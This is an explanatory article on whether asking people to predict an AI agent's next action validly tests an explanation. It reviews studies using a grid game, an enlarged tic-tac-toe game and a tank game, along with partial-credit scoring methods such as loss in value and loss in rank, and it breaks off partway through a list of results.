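# When predicting an AI agent's next action is a valid test of an explanation, and when it is not

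## What is a next-action prediction task, and what is it supposed to show?

Explainable AI research tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to the people who use, check or build them. Researchers have invented many kinds of explanation and need to test whether each one works. A popular test is to ask people to predict what the system will do next. If people who saw the explanation predict better than people who did not, the researchers take this as a sign that the explanation improved their understanding. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) describes prediction as an important and widely used way to assess human understanding.

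### The terms, in one small game

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses a very simple game in which a red triangle on a grid has to reach a green square. The triangle can set off upwards or downwards. The grid also contains coloured shapes, some of which are harmless and some of which end the game with a penalty if the triangle steps on them.

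The red triangle is the agent: an AI system that chooses a series of actions, in this case moves across the grid. The rule by which it picks an action in each situation is its policy. Nobody writes the policy by hand. The agent learns it through reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error in which the game pays out a reward for reaching the green square and a negative reward for hitting a hazard. Over many games the agent builds up an estimate, Q(s, a), of the future reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. The policy is then to take whichever action has the highest estimate:

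π(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a)

The formula also shows why anyone would want an explanation, since Q is a single number that doesn't include the reasons behind it. In one example from the study, the estimates average 9.85 along the upper path and 9.69 along the lower one, so the agent goes up. You can't tell from those two numbers whether the upper path is shorter or the lower one runs past something dangerous.

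An explanation is anything researchers show a person to help them understand the agent's behaviour. It could be the two numbers, a coloured map of the estimates, or a sentence saying that the lower path passes close to dangerous blue squares. The person ends up with a mental model, an internal picture of how the system works. This can be as thin as "it usually goes up" or as useful as "it keeps away from blue squares and otherwise takes the short way round". With a good enough mental model, a person can simulate the agent, which means working out in their head what it will do on a map they have not seen. Mueller and colleagues (2019) write in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* that a good mental model helps a user interpret, predict and mentally simulate a system, and understand its limits.

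The last term, the explanation goal, is what a particular person should be able to do once they have the explanation. For example, someone who has to walk past a robot needs to know which way it will turn, while someone who wants it to take the other route needs to know what to clear off the floor.

### How a session runs

A prediction task is a test in which a person says what the agent will do next and researchers score the answer against what it does. Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, ran a fairly typical one, with 69 participants who had no background in AI. Two agents, Blue and Red, played an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe on a board of 36 squares, where four in a row wins. The participants' job was to anticipate Blue. A session lasted two hours and went like this:

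1. Participants sit through a 25-minute hands-on tutorial on the game, the agents and the explanations, then practise on the first three moves of a trial game.
2. They watch Blue play and look at explanations of the moves it has already made. Blue estimates its chances of winning, losing and drawing for every square, and gives each square a score equal to the win percentage minus the loss percentage. Three charts beside the board display those scores.
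3. Before Blue's next move, they name the square they think it will take.
4. They write a few sentences on why, and rate their confidence from 1 to 10.
5. Blue moves. They see the real move with its scores, write down any flaw they notice in the agent's reasoning, say what they would change, and go on to the next prediction.

Each participant made 17 predictions over three games. The simplest way to score a prediction is as right or wrong, but Koujalgi and colleagues argue that this is too crude when the agent has many moves to choose from, and propose partial credit.

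A prediction score means little without a comparison, because people learn a good deal just by watching the agent. Hamid and colleagues randomly assigned sessions to one of two versions of the explanations and compared the two groups. Other researchers include a group that gets no explanation. In *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022), a study of a system that sorts inputs into forged and authentic, that group had to predict the system's outputs from the raw inputs alone.

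The forgery study also differs from the board game in that participants saw an explanation of the case they had to predict, with only the verdict hidden. In the board game, charts for the upcoming move would nearly give away the answer, so participants had to apply what they had learned from earlier moves. Reading an explanation and generalising from one are different skills, so the same percentage correct could mean quite different things in the two designs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, found three earlier studies that used the same items for explaining and for testing, and said there was a serious need for consensus on procedure.

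### From a score to a conclusion

According to *Alterfactual Explanations*, a good explanation should help users build a correct mental model of a system, which should then let them predict its decisions. Researchers who use the prediction test reason in the other direction, inferring a better mental model from better predictions and crediting the explanation for it.

There is a decent case for using prediction to test understanding. *Micro-entries* (2020), a paper on evaluating mental models, starts from the fact that people want to understand a system so they know when to rely on it. Someone who consistently predicts its outputs correctly should therefore have a more complete mental model than someone who keeps being surprised. Prediction is also more concrete than self-report, because a person can sincerely say that an explanation was very clear and then get every move wrong.

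The researchers observe only which explanation each participant saw and what each participant predicted. If they assigned participants to groups at random, a reliable difference in scores shows that the explanation affected the predictions. But they can only assume that it did so by changing participants' mental models of the agent, because nobody observed those models. A participant might pick up a cue from the display that happens to work, without having a real mental model of the agent.

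A better mental model also doesn't necessarily produce better predictions. Someone may know that the triangle avoids blue squares and still misjudge which of two crowded paths passes closer to them, because simulation takes effort and accuracy as well as knowledge. The prediction task is also usually a proxy task, meaning that it stands in for some real use of the system. Hamid and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions in their study had no effect on the game, and that people may behave differently when they have a real decision to make.

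A high score is evidence of a good mental model to the extent that people with good mental models get high scores more often than people with poor ones. If people can score nearly as well by guessing, copying or habit, even a high score is weak evidence. *Micro-entries* raises the related concern that simple prediction tasks may not reveal whether people know *why* the predicted result will happen.

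### Where the test came from

The idea is older than the current interest in explainable AI. One study that later researchers cite for it, by Muramatsu and Pratt (2001), was about search engines, which quietly alter what people type, for instance by dropping very common words or adding other forms of a word. Hearst (2009), in *Query Specification*, describes how 14 participants tried set queries on pairs of search engines that handled the queries differently. The participants had to state what they expected before seeing the results, and then explain what came back.

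For the query "to be or not to be", ten of the 14 participants expected pages about Shakespeare or Hamlet. One engine discarded every word as too common and returned nothing, and nine participants could not give an explanation remotely like what had happened. Only five expected "fire boat" and "boat fire" to give different results, and only five had a vaguely accurate account of the difference. The predictions showed what participants believed about a hidden mechanism but did not test an explanation of it, and the follow-up questions tested whether participants could make sense of being wrong.

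Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, gave the test its standard form in machine learning, with two versions. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and predicts the system's output, whether or not that output is correct. In the grid game, the person would see a map and predict whether the triangle will go up or down. In counterfactual simulation, as they defined it, the person also sees the output and says what would need to change for the system to produce a different one. If the triangle went up, the person would say which shape would have to be moved to send it down.

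The second term has since changed meaning. Hase and Bansal reversed the question by giving people a changed input and asking them to predict the system's behaviour on it. For example, after seeing the triangle go up, people might be asked which way it would go if the blue squares were in the upper half of the grid. To Hase and Bansal's knowledge, nobody had measured this for machine learning models before. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the later sense to test explanations of language models.

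Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed simulation tests for judging an explanation's general quality when the researcher has no specific end-goal. If the researcher has a concrete application in mind, such as doctors making diagnoses, they held that the best evaluation is to have doctors make diagnoses. They also said that an evaluation should match the claimed contribution. The later use of simulation as a general measure of success fits a little awkwardly with the tests' original purpose.

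Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, were more explicit about the conditions for using a prediction task. They listed eleven methods for drawing out a person's mental model, including interviews, diagrams and thinking aloud, and described prediction as a "frugal" method that offers a quick view of that model. But they also wanted researchers to collect a confidence rating and a free response in which people justify their prediction or answer a question about what else might have happened. The confidence rating helps separate a lucky guess from a settled expectation, and the written reasons can show whether a right answer came from a right idea. Reading and categorising the responses makes the method less frugal. The researcher also needs a clear rationale for choosing the cases that people predict.

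Hoffman and colleagues also recommended using more than one method, because results on different tasks may disagree. In a study they cite by St-Cyr and Burns (2002), people who were better able to draw an adequate diagram of a system did not make better predictions. Hoffman and colleagues presented the whole chain from explanation to mental model to performance as a hypothesis, and warned readers not to assume that a measure of performance also measures the mental model.

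### A prediction score as evidence of success

In the study with the red triangle, Alabdulkarim and colleagues used this inference to test a new kind of explanation. Alongside the agent, they trained one additional model for each source of reward to estimate how strongly that source influences each part of the grid. To explain a choice, their program compares the path the agent took with the path the user expected, and describes the difference in a sentence about dangerous obstacles or closeness to the goal.

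They recruited 81 people online and divided them into four groups. One group received these "experiential" explanations, another saw a heatmap of the agent's estimated rewards, another saw the average estimates for the two paths, and the last learned only which way the agent had gone. Everyone predicted whether the agent would go up or down on three maps. The researchers made sure the first prediction was wrong by deciding which shape was dangerous only after the participant had answered. This gave everyone a mistaken expectation to correct. The same shape stayed dangerous on the second and third maps, and only those predictions counted.

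| Explanation | Second map correct | Third map correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 90% | 95% | 86% (18 of 21 people) |
| Heatmap | 79% | 79% | 63% (12 of 19) |
| Average estimates | 81% | 81% | 67% (14 of 21) |
| None | 75% | 70% | 55% (11 of 20) |

Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time, so even the group without explanations had learned something from watching. The experiential group did significantly better than that group, but its lead over the heatmap and average-estimate groups was not statistically significant. Its lead over the average-estimate group was only four people. The statistics therefore don't fully support the paper's summary that people predicted better with experiential explanations than with other standard types.

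Alabdulkarim and colleagues also conclude that their explanations help people *understand* the agent, and participants' written reasons support this conclusion better than their prediction scores do. In the experiential group, 71% of participants reasoned with the kinds of information their explanation contained, such as which shapes were dangerous, compared with 21% for heatmaps and 28% for average estimates. People in the latter two groups relied heavily on what the agent had done before. The written reasons are evidence of how participants reached their predictions, which a prediction score alone does not show, and Hoffman and colleagues had asked for this sort of evidence.

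The game also suits the test unusually well, because knowing which shape is dangerous is enough to predict nearly every action, and the experiential explanation states which shape that is. On a grid this small, understanding the agent is almost the same as being able to predict it, but it would be risky to assume this of a self-driving car in traffic.

### Valid for what?

A test is valid for a stated purpose if its scores support the conclusion that someone draws from them. The same test can therefore be valid for one purpose and not for another. For example, an accurate thermometer reading is a valid measure of whether a patient has a fever but a poor measure of what is causing it.

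Showing that a measure is valid takes some work. When Hoffman and colleagues designed a questionnaire on how satisfying people find an explanation, they had 35 practitioners judge whether each item belonged in it, and then checked whether the ratings differed between good explanations and deliberately bad ones. A prediction task needs its own argument for validity, which will depend on what the explanation is for. The same researchers list ten questions that lead people to seek an explanation. One is "What will it do next?" Others are how the system works, why it did not do something else, and how to avoid its failures.

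In *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020) sorted the goals of explanation by type of user and found a similar range. A member of the public may want to know which personal data a system uses, while an engineer may want to find the fault in a model. They concluded that different goals call for different measures. They list predicting a system's output as one way to study a user's mental model of the system, along with interviews, questionnaires and predicting when the system will fail.

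Even the makers of the grid game had more than one goal. They imagine a robot that takes a long route because it has learned to avoid the stairs, and a user who blocks off the stairs after learning this. For that user, the obvious test is whether they think of blocking the stairs, which their score at guessing left or right measures only indirectly.

Hamid and colleagues have urged researchers to use prediction tasks only to test explanations that aim to help people predict what an agent will do. Whether they are right depends on the goals for which correctly predicting an agent's next action shows that an explanation has worked, and the goals for which it shows little or nothing. A prediction score alone cannot identify those goals.

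## How should a wrong prediction be scored?

The simplest method, which researchers still use, is to treat every wrong prediction as equally wrong. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people saw situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man alongside a decision tree (a chart of if-then rules for picking a move) and inferred which move the tree would produce. Their accuracy was the proportion of moves they got right.

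Scoring each prediction as right or wrong works reasonably well when there are only a few possible actions. But an agent takes one action at a time, so every extra option adds another way to be wrong. A blind guess between two paths will be right half the time, while a blind guess among 36 squares will be right about once in 36 attempts. Koujalgi and colleagues point out that an agent in the strategy game StarCraft has about 10²⁶ legal actions at an average step. Even a person who knew that agent extremely well would almost never predict its exact action.

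When nearly everyone fails, researchers can't distinguish a group that had a good explanation from a group that had a bad one. This is a floor effect. A ceiling effect is the same problem when nearly everyone passes, and asking an easier question can replace a floor effect with a ceiling effect. Koujalgi and colleagues imagine a self-driving car approaching a construction zone where cones mark the lane. Most people may correctly answer "Will it hit any cones?", since it has only two possible answers. Asking "Which cone will it hit, if any?" gives the researcher more information, but under right-or-wrong scoring, a person who names a cone next to the one the car hits scores no better than a person who names a cone at the far end of the zone.

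### Predicting one square out of 36

Koujalgi and colleagues ran into both effects in a study with 86 adults, none of whom studied computer science. It used the enlarged tic-tac-toe game, on a board nine squares wide and four high. The game, the agent and the displays came from Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*

The agent's neural network scores each square as the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, so a square with a 50% chance of a win and a 30% chance of a loss scores 0.20. Scores run from −1 to 1, and squares that are already full should get very low scores.

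The three displays arrange these scores in different ways:

- **Scores Through-Time** adds a column each time the agent moves. The column contains 36 small rectangles, one per square, each at the height of that square's score. The square the agent took appears in the agent's own colour.
- **Scores On-the-Board** has 36 small charts in the same layout as the board, so a person can follow how the score of a single square has changed during the game.
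- **Scores Best-to-Worst** sorts all 36 squares by score after each move, with the best on the left. Older moves fade to lighter greys.

The researchers randomly assigned people to eight groups. One group saw no display, three saw one display each, three saw two, and one saw all three. Everyone watched an agent named Sky play three games against different opponents and then predicted four of its moves. They could rewind the game and study the scores for earlier moves, but the scores for the next move stayed hidden until they had answered.

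Ten people got the first prediction right, three the second, three the third and 80 the fourth. Three out of 86 is about what you would expect if everyone had picked an empty square at random. With only three correct answers among eight groups, at least five groups scored zero. When answers were scored as right or wrong, the groups did not differ significantly on any prediction.

But the participants were clearly not picking at random. On the second prediction, 62% of them chose the same wrong square, G3, and on the third, 44% chose E2. Both positions offered a move that made three in a row, a sensible move to expect from an agent trying to get four. Right-or-wrong scoring gives these people the same zero as someone who chose a useless corner.

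### Partial credit from the agent's scores

Koujalgi and colleagues' solution is to use the agent's own scores to decide how wrong a prediction was. If the agent rated two squares almost equally, then confusing them is a small mistake. Their first measure is loss in value:

LV(â, aᵢ) = V(â) − V(aᵢ)

Here â is the action the agent took, aᵢ is the action that person i predicted, and V is the agent's score for an action. A correct prediction has a loss of zero.

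In the first position, the agent's best square had a score of 0.2118 and its second-best had 0.2009, so a person who predicted the second-best square lost 0.2118 − 0.2009 = 0.0109. In the second position, the top two scores were 0.2438 and 0.2011, so a person who made the same kind of mistake lost 0.0427, about four times as much. The top two scores were closer in the first position, so people should find that decision harder to predict.

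Values don't always have such a clear meaning, so the second measure uses only the order of the squares. Loss in rank is

LR(â, aᵢ) = R(â) − R(aᵢ)

where R is an action's place in the agent's ranking. If the best square has rank 1, the formula as printed gives a negative number for a wrong prediction. The published results are positive, so it makes sense to read loss in rank as the number of places between the two squares. Predicting the second-best square costs one place in both of the positions above, which loses the information that one decision was much closer than the other.

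The third measure, discretised loss in rank, sorts these losses into a few bins:

DLR(â, aᵢ) = D(LR(â, aᵢ))

D can be any rule for grouping predictions. Koujalgi and colleagues used American school grades. Predicting one of the agent's top four squares earned an A, one of the next four a B, one of the next four a C, one of the next four the letter grade D, and any lower square an F. These grades are easy to read on a chart, but predicting the fourth-best square scores the same as predicting the best.

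Their last measure, modified rank-biased overlap, gives one score to a whole group. The researchers rank the squares by how many votes each got in the group's predictions, leaving out squares that got none. They then compare this ranking with the agent's by counting how many squares the two share in their top one, top two, top three, and so on. The score combines these overlaps, giving the most weight to the top places. It runs from 0, for lists with nothing in common, to 1.

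On the fourth prediction, everyone who saw only the On-the-Board display chose the correct square, yet the standard formula gave this group 0.57. It gave 0.65 to the group without any display, even though some of its members had chosen the agent's third-best square. The first group scored lower because its list of chosen squares had only one entry. Koujalgi and colleagues changed the formula so that a short list no longer lowers a group's score, and the scores became 1.000 for the first group and 0.955 for the second.

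Even the modified version discards a lot of information. A group that splits ten to one between two squares produces the same list as one that splits six to five. Each group also gets only one number, so researchers can't see how much its members vary, which they would need to know for an ordinary statistical test.

### What the finer scores revealed

The new measures produced one statistically significant result. On the first prediction, people who saw the On-the-Board and Best-to-Worst displays together were further off in rank than the other groups (p = 0.042). With that group removed, the remaining differences were not significant (p = 0.68). Right-or-wrong scoring did not show the group's larger errors because nobody in it found the correct square, and hardly anyone in the other groups did either.

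| Displays shown | Average loss in rank, first prediction | Average loss in rank, all four | Average loss in value, all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 4.4 | 0.056 |
| On-the-Board | 7.2 | 4.2 | 0.053 |
| Best-to-Worst | 7.1 | 3.9 | 0.077 |
| Through-Time | 5.1 | 4.6 | 0.071 |
| Through-Time and Best-to-Worst | 6.5 | 4.2 | 0.065 |
| Through-Time and On-the-Board | 9.6 | 4.3 | 0.054 |
| On-the-Board and Best-to-Worst | 15.4 | 5.9 | 0.067 |
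| All three | 6.8 | 4.1 | 0.070 |

This single result is too weak to establish that right-or-wrong scoring missed a real difference, although Koujalgi and colleagues interpret it that way. The people who saw all three displays also saw the supposedly harmful pair, and they did better than average on the same prediction. Also, a researcher who tests four predictions separately has roughly a 19% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck.

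The table also shows that the choice of measure can change which display looks best. Over all four predictions, the group that saw only the Best-to-Worst display had the lowest average loss in rank but the highest average loss in value. This is because of the fourth prediction, on which the group had the largest average losses of any group, 2.8 places and 0.168 in value. A loss of 2.8 places is small next to the 7.1 places the group lost on the first prediction, but 0.168 is more than its average losses in value on the other three predictions put together. On the first three predictions alone, this group had the lowest average loss in value too. Neither measure is obviously the right one, and these differences may well be noise, but researchers should pick a measure before they see the data, because otherwise they could report the same display as the best or the worst.

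Letter grades did not remove the floor and ceiling effects either. Scores on the second and third predictions went from the floor to the ceiling, because the wrong squares people often chose were among the agent's favourites and nearly everyone therefore got an A. Scores on the fourth prediction stayed at the ceiling.

Koujalgi and colleagues distinguish effects that the scoring creates from effects in the answers themselves. Partial credit can help if people gave different answers but right-or-wrong scoring treated them as equal. If most people gave the same answer, any formula based only on the chosen square will give those people the same score, so the researcher needs to ask about different positions.

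Other evidence on whether partial credit helps is mixed. The researchers' reanalysis of an earlier tank game with only four possible actions found no significant differences between groups. *Loss in Value* (Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 69-person study, scoring by loss in value showed visible differences between the two groups on six of the 17 predictions, while right-or-wrong scoring showed them on only one. Koujalgi and colleagues say it is unclear whether their techniques are good enough.

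### When the agent's scores are a poor guide

Partial credit requires scores from the agent. If its network outputs only an action, researchers can just mark a prediction right or wrong. If it can score any action on request, loss in value needs two scores, one for the action the agent took and one for the action the person predicted. Loss in rank normally needs a score for every possible action, which would be infeasible in StarCraft. Loss in value therefore looks more practical for very large games, although Koujalgi and colleagues tested their methods only on games with 36 and four actions.

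An agent also may not take the action it scores highest. Dodge and colleagues designed their agent to pick its move at random, with higher-scoring squares more likely to be picked. This randomness can matter a lot when scores are close. In a standard version of this method, with the setting they used, the chance of picking a square is proportional to exp(score / 0.1). In the first position above, the best square would then be only about 1.1 times as likely to be picked as the second-best. They used a variant, so the real odds may differ.

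Suppose the agent randomly draws the second-best square there, and a person had predicted the best. Their loss in value is 0.2009 − 0.2118 = −0.0109, which looks better than a perfect prediction. If the same person makes an equally large error in the other direction on the next move, their average loss is zero. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues avoid this by taking the absolute value of each loss, but the person still gets a worse score because of a random draw they could not have foreseen.

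A researcher could instead measure the gap between the predicted square and the agent's *highest-scoring* square, whatever the agent did. This gap can never be negative, and it seems fairer to someone who has worked out the agent's preferences, but it would not measure how well they predicted the agent's behaviour.

The scores can also be inaccurate. A well-calibrated agent wins about 60% of the time from positions where it estimates a 60% chance of winning. Dodge and colleagues trained their agent on the results of random play, with ten random games for each possible move. An estimate from ten games can easily be off by 0.3 on the −1 to 1 scale. The network smooths out some of this error by learning from many positions, but a gap of 0.0109 between two squares may still mean very little. The researchers described the finished agent as nowhere near optimal, though it beat a random opponent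 98.2% of the time. They then created weaker "mutant" agents by adding random noise to the network's internal weights, which changes the scores. Some participants suspected that one of these mutants, Sky, was playing randomly.

The measure can still be valid when the agent plays badly, because the task is to predict the agent's moves, including foolish ones. But the credit for a wrong prediction depends on the size of the gaps between the agent's scores, which can be misleading. If an agent gives every square a score between 0.20 and 0.24, every wrong prediction looks like a near miss. The same predictions would look much worse for an agent that ranked the squares in the same order but with much wider gaps. Researchers should therefore be wary of comparing losses in value between agents. Loss in rank avoids this problem, since stretching the scores doesn't change their order.

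Even if every action is scored perfectly, two actions of equal value may have little else in common. A square with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing scores 0.20, and so does one with a 20% chance of winning and an 80% chance of drawing. Someone who predicts the cautious move when the agent takes the risky one has zero loss in value, though they may have badly misjudged how the agent plays. Koujalgi and colleagues discuss a similar problem in basketball, where a researcher could group a two-point jump shot with a three-point jump shot because they look alike, or with a dunk because both are worth two points. Which mistakes should count as small depends on what the person needs to know.

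### Asking for probabilities instead

Researchers could also ask people how likely they think each action is, and score those probabilities. A common method is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability a person gave each action and what happened (1 for the action the agent took, 0 for all others). A lower score is better, and people get the best average score by reporting what they believe.

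Suppose two people both think G3 is the most likely move, but the agent takes D2. The first gave G3 a 90% chance and D2 10%, and the second gave G3 55% and D2 45%. Their Brier scores are 1.62 and about 0.61. Loss in value would give them the same score, because they named the same square. Asking for probabilities could therefore help with the clustering that remained under partial credit. Probabilities also work with an agent that exposes no scores, and they suit one that moves partly at random, since the best prediction of such an agent is a set of probabilities.

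Bondi and colleagues had people answer on a five-point scale from "definitely not present" to "definitely present". Koujalgi and colleagues later objected that the extra detail comes from the participants' certainty and not from the agent. This is a fair description, but it is a strange objection if the aim is to measure a person's mental model, since their certainty is part of that model.

Asking people for probabilities has disadvantages. Filling in 36 probabilities before every move would be exhausting, and people who understand the agent equally well may differ in how well they put numbers on their beliefs. The Brier score also gives no credit for closeness, so putting 90% on the agent's second-best square scores as badly as putting 90% on its worst. Researchers could multiply each square's loss in value by the person's probability for it, but then people could do best by putting all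 their probability on one safe square instead of reporting their doubts. Koujalgi and colleagues regard certainty as valuable and leave combining it with partial credit to future work.

If the agent's answer is a number, an easier option is to score predictions against its average answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), researchers asked a chatbot each question thousands of times and had people predict its average answer. Participants earned a ten-cent bonus for each prediction within 10% of that average. Averaging removes most of the luck from any single answer, but it can't be used when the answer is something like a square on a game board.

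### What better scoring cannot settle

Each of these methods assumes that the explanation's purpose is to help people predict the agent. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post on evaluating explanations, argues that researchers can say concretely what an explanation is worth only after they specify the task it should help with. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) takes the same approach, starting from a decision the explanation should improve.

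Dodge and colleagues designed the board game displays to help people compare several agents and rank them from best to worst, as someone might when choosing a self-driving car to buy. A person could be good at spotting the weaker of two players without being able to predict either one's next square. Loss in value can show that a display brought people's predictions closer to the agent's moves, but not whether it helped them choose the better agent.

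## What happens when the same people describe an agent and predict it?

If prediction scores are a good guide to understanding, an explanation that helps people describe an agent correctly should usually help them predict it too. A group at Oregon State University measured both abilities in the same people in two studies, each using a different game. In both studies, the people who gave better descriptions had no clear advantage at predicting, and they did worse on some of the agent's moves.

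### A tank with four targets

For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues built a small strategy game and recruited 124 people, none of whom studied computer science or had taken an AI course. Most (97) had played similar games for at least ten hours, so they already had their own ideas about good tactics.

The agent controls a tank on a map divided into four quarters, and at each decision it has to attack the object in one quarter. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points for damage to itself or to friendly objects. Once it has destroyed something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

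Like the agent in the grid game, the tank learned by trial and error to pick the action with the highest estimated future reward. But the researchers split the reward into six types, such as damage to enemy forts and destruction of friendly forts, and trained a separate neural network to estimate each type. The overall estimate for attacking target a in situation s is the sum of the six:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

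This keeps some of the reasons that a single number leaves out. For example, two targets might have the same total even though attacking one of them brings more points from enemies and puts a friendly fort at more risk.

The researchers tested two kinds of explanation, reward bars and saliency maps. Reward bars show the six estimates for each of the four targets, or 24 bars per decision. Saliency maps show which features of the situation the estimates depend on most. To make the maps, the researchers altered one property at a time, such as turning a friend into an enemy or changing an object's health by 30%, and measured how much the estimates changed. An object appeared brighter if altering it changed the estimates more. One group of participants saw the bars, one saw the maps, one saw both and one saw neither.

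Everyone went through the same 14 decisions. At each one, they looked at the map, predicted which object the agent would attack, and gave their reasons. They then saw the attack, along with whichever explanation their group received. After the last decision, they described the steps in the agent's overall approach in their own words.

### Better descriptions with both explanations

The researchers marked the descriptions against their own list of 18 ideas that people might express. Four basic ideas, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score, were worth 25% each. People earned a little extra for finer points and lost a little for errors, such as writing that the agent tried to preserve its own health.

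People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). This result is fairly solid, because the F-statistic implies a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation, and the p-value would still be 0.03 after correcting for the six possible comparisons between four groups. Neither explanation alone significantly improved scores compared with no explanation.

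The descriptions also differed in content. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent was maximising its score, 36 had seen the reward bars. Eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed the much less obvious fact that the agent expected penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. The researchers call this "paranoia". During training the agent had sometimes attacked at random to explore, and some of these attacks hit friendly objects. The random attacks stopped after training, but the agent's reward estimates still allowed for them.

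Finding this fault takes insight into the agent, but it would do little to help anyone predict the next attack. The trained agent seemed to attack friendly objects only when it had no other option, so the fault showed in its estimates but hardly at all in its behaviour.

The evidence for the maps' particular strengths is weaker. Fifteen people noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, and ten of them had seen the maps. Since about half of all participants saw the maps, you would expect seven or eight of the fifteen to have seen them even if the maps had no effect.

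### Easy, counter-intuitive and overloaded decisions

The predictions showed no such steady advantage. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved over the session. Anderson and colleagues explained this by examining individual decisions and identifying three kinds of situation.

Four decisions (2, 3, 5 and 13) were easy. At least 75% of the people with no explanation got them right, which left little room for an explanation to help.

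Another three decisions (4, 10 and 12) were counter-intuitive, and no group beat the 25% expected from guessing. At decision 4, most people expected the agent to attack an enemy tank, because it was weak or because it threatened a friendly object. The agent attacked a different enemy. Only 19 people predicted this, 13 of whom had seen the reward bars. At decisions 10 and 12, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones. Everyone who had seen only the reward bars got decision 10 wrong. The agent's own health was important there, and the researchers suspect that people needed the saliency maps to realise this.

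At decisions 6, 9 and 11, people with both explanations predicted least accurately of the four groups, and people with neither predicted most accurately. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that two explanations at once were overwhelming. At decision 6, one person without explanations correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A person with both explanations chose the wrong target after trying to account for the agent's own health, whether each object was a friend or an enemy, and a supposed preference for healthier enemies.

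The timing data fit this interpretation well. At every one of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations took longer than the average time without explanations plus the extra time taken by the maps-only group and the extra time taken by the bars-only group. They also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer report on the same experiment, adds the results of a questionnaire on mental workload. Seeing both explanations imposed a disproportionately high workload. Anderson and colleagues distinguish the effort of solving a problem from the effort of dealing with the explanation itself, such as working out which part is relevant. Someone who spends most of their energy searching through bars and maps has less left for predicting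 what the tank will do.

It is much less certain that the overload made people's predictions worse. If the four groups had finished in a random order at every decision, the group with both explanations would come last and the group with neither would come first at one decision in 12, on average. If the decisions were also independent, this would happen three or more times in about 10% of such experiments. The researchers also identified these three decisions after seeing the results. They argue against pooling all the decisions because effects in opposite directions cancel out. That is reasonable, but the claim then depends on a few hand-picked cases. There were also no significant differences between the groups under Koujalgi and colleagues' partial-credit scoring.

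### A revised display for the board game

A second comparison comes from the study by Hamid and colleagues, in which 69 participants each made 17 predictions in the enlarged tic-tac-toe game. One group saw the original display, and the other saw a version that a team of AI practitioners had revised. The team had reviewed the original from the point of view of Abi, a fictional user who is wary of unfamiliar technology and likes to gather plenty of information before acting. They made 13 changes, nine of them to the explanations.

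Participants mentioned two changes far more than the rest. In the revised version, they could hover over any square's score to see the exact chances of a win, loss or draw. They could also always see a list of the five squares the agent had scored highest for the move it had just made, with the figures for each. Thirty-four people used the original version and 35 used the revised version.

The researchers asked participants to understand and describe the agent, and measured how well they did so with a concept score. This is a mark given to a person's written answers according to the correct and incorrect ideas in them. The researchers sorted everything people wrote into 35 ideas. The agent's creator then chose ten of these as signs of good or poor understanding and set a weight, or a range of possible weights, for each. The final weights were as follows:

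| Idea in a participant's answers | Points per mention |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't consider its opponent's moves | 15 |
| The agent missed a chance to win or block | 11 |
| The agent doesn't pick high-scoring squares | 10 |
| The agent miscalculated the score of a particular square | 7 |
| The agent chose wrongly because its square didn't have a high score | 7 |
| The agent picks high-scoring squares | 2 |
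| The opponent is random or illogical | −2 |
| The agent is random or illogical | −5 |
| The agent drags the game out | −5 |
| The agent is learning, or may be | −15 |

The researchers multiplied each idea's points by the number of times the person expressed it, then added up the results. Someone who wrote once that the agent ignores its opponent and once that it picks high-scoring squares would get 17 points. Someone who noted after three different moves that the agent had missed a chance to win or block would get 33, although they expressed only one idea.

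Repetition raised scores a great deal. A person who expressed all six correct ideas once, with no errors, would get 52 points. The average score was 109.12 with the original display and 129.06 with the revised one, so more than half of the average in each group must have come from people repeating themselves. Mentioning a missed chance two more times would add more points than the gap of about 20 between the groups. The researchers asked about flaws after every predicted move, which gave talkative people many opportunities to score, and some of them may have written more without understanding more.

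The same problem affects a comparison within the revised group. The 27 people who referred to the exact percentages or the top-five list averaged 143.67 points, against 79.75 for the eight who mentioned neither. Hamid and colleagues treat this as very strong evidence that these features improved people's mental models. But people chose for themselves what to mention, and those who write more are likely to mention more features and more ideas about the agent.

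The weights also depend on judgement. The agent's creator knew better than anyone how it worked, but still had to decide which facts about it mattered most and by how much. People could earn points for two opposite claims, that the agent picks high-scoring squares and that it doesn't. Both might be fair comments on different moves, but it is strange for one to earn five times as much as the other. The researchers tried four sets of weights within the creator's ranges, and participants' rankings barely changed. The bottom ten were the same people under all four, as were nine of the top ten. However, all four sets came from the same person's judgement, and repetition earned extra points under all of them.

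A simpler count provides better evidence that the revised display helped. For each idea, the researchers compared how many people in each group expressed it at least once, which removes the advantage of repetition. Three of the ten ideas showed significant differences:

- The odds of saying that the agent doesn't consider its opponent's moves were 4.56 times higher with the revised display.
- The odds of saying that it picks high-scoring squares were 4.04 times higher.
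- The odds of calling it random or illogical were 3.7 times lower.

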